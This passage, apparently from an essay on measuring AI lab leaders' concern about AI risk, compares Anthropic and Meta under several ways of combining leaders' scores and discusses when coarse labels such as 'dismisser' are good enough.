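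Each company has other leaders too. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. At Meta, Wang has written about misuse, and the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and added a worried comment. On the same scale from 0 to 4, again leaving out power concentration, reasonable ranges might be 3–4 for Amodei, 2–4 for Kaplan, 1–2 for Zuckerberg, 2–3 for Wang and 2–4 for Zhao. Under the weighted rule, Amodei's score counts for 70% of Anthropic's and Kaplan's for 30%, while Zuckerberg's counts for 70% of Meta's, Wang's for 20% and Zhao's for 10%.

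| Rule | Anthropic | Meta | Who is more concerned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive only | 3–4 | 1–2 | Anthropic |
| Average | 2.5–4 | 1.7–3 | Undecided |
| Most concerned leader | 3–4 | 2–4 | Undecided |
| Weighted by authority | 2.7–4 | 1.3–2.4 | Anthropic |

Zuckerberg controls Meta and can overrule Wang and Zhao, so the weighted rule makes sense as the main rule for predicting what the company will do. Under that rule, Anthropic's leaders are more concerned than Meta's. Under two of the other rules, the ranges overlap, so the comparison is undecided. The overlap is mostly due to limited evidence about Kaplan, Wang and Zhao, and a few good interviews with them would do more to settle the comparison than a better formula.

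Meta's label is no longer certain. In early 2025 Meta was a dismisser under every rule, but now its most concerned leader scores at least 2 and its leaders' average could fall on either side of the line between dismisser and believer. Zuckerberg's own profile hardly changed in that time, but he hired different people.

A lab's record should also have separate entries for the company's safety practices and its lobbying, so readers don't have to infer them from the leaders' beliefs. Those entries would be the most informative part of xAI's record.

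### When a label is good enough

A coarse label does no harm if it refers to one person, one danger and one period. A journalist can fairly write that LeCun dismissed extinction risk while he was at Meta, since he did so repeatedly and said nothing in those years that suggests otherwise. Labels also work for a first sort, such as deciding which of several hundred executives deserve a full profile, provided "unknown" is an option.

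Some questions are about public positions. For example, a campaigner who wants to know which chief executives might endorse a new statement on extinction can reasonably start with those who endorsed the last one, whatever they privately believe.

A researcher comparing labs can test whether the labels are good enough by changing the doubtful ones. Three doubtful labels give 2³ = 8 possible combinations, and it takes a few minutes to calculate the result for each. If believers come out ahead in all eight, the comparison doesn't depend on those three labels. If they come out ahead in five, the researcher should publish all eight results.
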